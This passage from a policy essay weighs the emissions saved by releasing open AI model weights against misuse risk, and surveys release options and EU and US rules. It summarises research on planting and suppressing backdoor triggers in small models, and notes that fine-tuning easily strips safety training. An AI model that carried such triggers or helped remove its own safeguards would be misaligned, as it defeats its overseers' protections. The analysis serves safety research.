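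A release can therefore be a good decision even if its climate benefit does not outweigh its misuse risk. But because the break-even values are low, emissions savings cannot justify a release that its other benefits would not justify, unless all the other considerations are almost exactly balanced.

The major assessments of open models seem to reflect this, since they give lower emissions little or no place among the benefits. NTIA's report, which drew on 332 public comments, emphasises that open models let more people take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and let users keep their data private. Its chapters cover public safety, geopolitics, social effects, and competition, innovation and research. Its summary and chapter headings do not list lower emissions as a benefit.

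Kapoor and colleagues arrange the benefits differently but reach a similar result. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) summarises their list as innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power.

Basdevant and colleagues list 15 possible benefits of openness in a paper that came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, companies and non-profits, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. The thirteenth is more resource-efficient training and inference, with "environmental impact" in brackets and no figure. The paper's examples include open software such as vLLM, which lets models run with less compute. The efficiency claim differs from Meta's, because more efficient training lowers the emissions of runs that people still carry out.

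None of these assessments sets a monetary value or a probability at which the risks of openness would outweigh its benefits. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls it "extremely difficult" to quantify the risks and benefits that open models add. The July 2024 report concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they would never be needed. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models trail closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. That advice was reasonable when open models had shown little ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the conclusion about the evidence is now more than two years old.

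The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, also leaves others to weigh the climate benefit against the misuse risk. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights the finding that misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace. The difficulty of tracing misuse makes Δp harder to estimate, even after a release.

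## Release choices that keep part of the saving

Developers have options between publishing everything and keeping a model secret. Basdevant and colleagues divide a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which a developer can publish more or less openly. Each option spares other people some computation and lets the developer prevent some misuse, but the amounts vary a great deal.

### Access without a public download

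A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers saves them from having to pretrain their own, without releasing the weights. The provider can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close a customer's account. OpenAI tightly limited such fine-tuning in 2025, but Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI shows that hosted training can be very extensive. Hosted training doesn't help people who need the weights themselves.

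A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Approved groups can then do nearly everything a public release would allow, but any of them can leak the weights. If each of 100 groups has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The first Llama models leaked this way. A developer can lower the risk by having researchers run their experiments on its own computers, so that nobody else gets a copy of the weights.

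### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model until the release. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

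OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.ai's temporary one. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, now explains how to run the model locally. The company acknowledged in advance that it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

Delaying a release by two weeks reduces its climate benefit very little. Suppose, as before, that the release avoids one training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that this run was equally likely to start at any time in the next two years. Two weeks is 1.9% of that period, so the delay loses about $33,000 of the $1.7 million benefit.

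The security benefit of the delay is harder to judge. Two weeks helps a browser maker far more than a hospital, and the partners could find many more flaws in that time than anyone could fix. A delay is worth more if the developer says beforehand which test result would stop the release, because otherwise it may go ahead whatever the results.

### Data and tools without the large weights

A developer can publish its training data, recipes and evaluation tools but keep the large model on its own servers. Development took about 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, so another team that reused these materials could in principle avoid most of a similar project's computation, though it would still have to do the final training run. In practice it would save less, because it would have to test whether the recipe worked for its own model.

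This option helps companies that insist on training from scratch more than it helps most criminals. Those companies gain little from someone else's weights but a lot from data and records of failed experiments. Most criminals would gain a lot from the weights but little from the rest, because repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, even with free data and a perfect recipe.

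Training data also lets outsiders check a model in ways that weights don't. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says companies would have to hand over their training data before others could really test or reproduce their work. But the data itself can be harmful, as LAION-5B was, so a developer has to examine it before publishing it.

### Small "analog" models

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose legally requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small analog of it within one to three months. The company would distil the analog from the large model, using a similar architecture, the same training data and 0.5–5% as many weights. Outsiders could study the analog, and the company could apply their findings to the original.

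The proposal depends on whether findings carry over from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour in small models. They then suppressed the behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights by changing its internal activity. The same change, translated for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another study transferred similar changes from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

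These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models and that the research is at an early stage. If safety fixes carry over from the analog to the original, attacks developed on the analog may carry over too.

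They estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion weights as follows:

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the large model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

This is about 0.1% of a frontier training budget, but it doesn't seem to fit the requirement to use the same data. At an assumed 400 trillion operations per second, 5,700 GPU-hours are enough to train a model of this size on about 170 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, using all of them would take:

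6 × 8 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 490,000 GPU-hours

That would cost about $6 million at the same price per hour and emit about 220 tonnes at Olmo 3's rate of 0.45 kg per GPU-hour. A company could train on a sample of the data instead, but the analog would be a less faithful copy.

Releasing an analog probably prevents little training. People who only need a small model can already download many, and those who want the analog want it for its relation to a large model they couldn't have trained. Unless the company would have made a small version anyway, the duty to release one would add emissions. The reason for releasing analogs therefore has to be their value for safety research.

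### Removing hazardous material before training

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, by teaching it to refuse or by suppressing what it knows. Anyone with the weights can undo most of this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns the dangerous material.

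They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions without most of the text related to biological threats. To make these versions, a program that used little compute first searched for suspicious terms and flagged the pretraining documents that contained enough of them, about 8% of the total. The strictest version left out every flagged document. For another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.

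O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. On the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning didn't fall.

The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining much better than models with the usual safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and the models still contained less of the filtered knowledge than the unfiltered model. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge. This matters for open models because most people who fine-tune them don't want to remove a safeguard but may do so by accident.

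A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding a conventional safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied dangerous information. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 34 GPU-hours, so the computing needed would not stop an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be collecting good training material, which takes money and expertise.

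The models were also small, text-only and less capable than other open models of their size. The tests were multiple-choice questions, which measure a model's knowledge but not its ability to help someone carry out a project. Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents.

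Filtering keeps nearly all the computational saving, since users still get the weights. The language model that reviewed documents added less than 1% to training compute. The whole filtering run took 80 GPUs a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If filtering time grew in proportion to the data, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 78,000 GPU-hours to filter, under 3% of the GPU-hours in its training run. But developers have to filter the data before pretraining, because applying the method to a finished model means training it again.

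### The options compared

| Option | Computation that others are still spared | Misuse that the developer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Pretraining, and much of development if data and recipes are public | Almost none after the first download |
| Weights trained on filtered data | Pretraining, except for users who need the removed subject | Some misuse that depends on the removed knowledge |
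| Delayed release | Pretraining, except for runs that start during the delay | Misuse during the delay, and attacks that defenders have prepared for |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Pretraining, for approved groups | Most misuse, until someone leaks a copy |
| Hosted access with fine-tuning | Pretraining, for anyone who doesn't need the weights | Whatever the provider detects and blocks |
| Small analog model | A few small training runs | Misuse that requires the large model's abilities |
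| Data, recipes and tests only | Much of development, but no final runs | Misuse by people who can't afford to train a model |

A developer can combine these. It might publish a small model and its filtered data, and keep the largest model on its servers.

Misuse of GLM-5.3 is hard to prevent under any release option that ends in a public download. The model's skill at hacking comes from practice and from a general ability to program, and that general ability is what most users want. Removing texts about computer security from the training data would probably make the model less useful to defenders and might not remove the skill. Hosted access with registration prevents more misuse, but it would not let users keep passwords and keys in-house, as Hugging Face did in July by running its own copy of GLM-5.2.

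The decision is easier for image generators, because releasing them openly saves little in emissions. Training Stable Diffusion emitted 11 tonnes, so avoiding a second such run is worth about $2,000 at $190 a tonne. Filtering the training data does little to prevent deepfakes of a particular person, because users can supply photographs of that person themselves. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can at least try to block abuse.

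Restricting a model can also backfire. Hosted access to GPT-3 didn't stop Meta from training the similar OPT models and publishing most of them. The same could happen whenever access restrictions exclude someone who can afford to train a replacement and wants to publish it.

### What EU law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act covers both energy use and misuse, but it exempts many open models from the energy requirement. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption under an annex. Providers that don't know the figure can estimate it from the computation used. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but providers don't have to publish it.

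| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including energy use | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy on copyright | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks | Doesn't apply | Applies |

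To qualify for the exemptions, a provider has to release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. The provider also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). It doesn't have to publish the training data. The law firm Slaughter and May says a licence doesn't count as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users.

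Open-source models lose the exemptions if they pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties then apply to them. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that level. *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, lists grounds for designation such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

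Llama 3.1 405B would fail both conditions for the exemption. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The five recent open models for which Epoch AI estimates the training compute, from Qwen3-235B to Kimi K2.5, each took less than 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If their licences are suitable and the Commission does not designate the models, their developers need not document their energy use.

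At DeepSeek-V3's estimated rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations emits about 1,700 tonnes. An open developer can therefore emit that much in a final training run and tell the public that the release saves emissions, without having to give regulators an energy figure. The only data on these models' energy use come from voluntary reports and outside estimates.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The proposal mainly concerned later dates for high-risk AI systems and left the exemption for open models unchanged. Parliament and national governments can change the proposal, so developers relying on the exemption should check the current text.

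### What the United States reviews

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open models rather than restrict them, and to be ready to act if the evidence changed. Developers see little of what happens to a model after it is downloaded, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that tracking through distribution channels would give a better picture of open models' effects.

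President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of AI models. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of cyber capability, and developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Under the order's terms, it cannot be interpreted as a basis for compulsory licensing. None of its reported terms concern energy use.

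The version of the Trump administration's AI framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August covered only closed-source models and stated that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to sources in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). People familiar with the process told Fortune (2026) the same. Officials said at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) covered a report that they were preparing the extension by 13 August.

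The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Open models were excluded at first, but outsiders can't check whether they still are without the published text.

If the US government's voluntary risk review is meant to catch dangerous abilities in time, open models need it more than hosted ones, yet it excludes them. A company can restrict a hosted model after a bad test result, but testing an open model is useful mainly before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the exclusion covers both American open models and the capable Chinese ones that many US companies use. But adding open models to a voluntary review would achieve little if Chinese developers declined to take part.

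Chinese rules don't fill this gap. According to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, they are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

### Broad release or thresholds

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights. It says organisations can build on a model "without training one from scratch", but discusses this in terms of access and cost and doesn't mention emissions. It also calls for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which would keep some of the saving even where the weights of large models stay private.

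Its best argument is about dependence on a few providers. Attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and adapt. If only a few companies control such models, a breach or a mistaken refusal at one can affect everyone who relies on that company. Hugging Face's experience in July is an example. The letter acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights, but calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

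That condition is reasonable for scams, which happen often enough to measure, but it works badly for a rare disaster, because the disaster itself might be the first demonstration.

Supporters of thresholds want developers to remain free to publish most models, but want the most capable ones to pass tests first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, based on how safe a developer has shown a model to be. In a statement responding to the letter, Anthropic opposes a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. It wants testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks to be compulsory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

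The strongest reason for this is that attack and defence can take very different amounts of time. Anthropic fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Sharing the model with defenders wouldn't close that gap. Anthropic presents this as a worry to test, and it has a commercial interest in rules that slow down free competitors, though that interest doesn't make the argument about timing wrong.

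Setting the threshold is a separate problem. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These limits would probably not have covered Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7 took less than half the threshold amount of compute, and Z.ai spent only $216 million on research compute. Yet Z.ai later released the strongest open model for hacking.

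Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Such a threshold would catch a model like GLM-5.3, but only if someone tested the model before its weights were released. Compute is much easier to check and is a good guide to the emissions of a training run, but it is a poorer guide to what the finished model can do.
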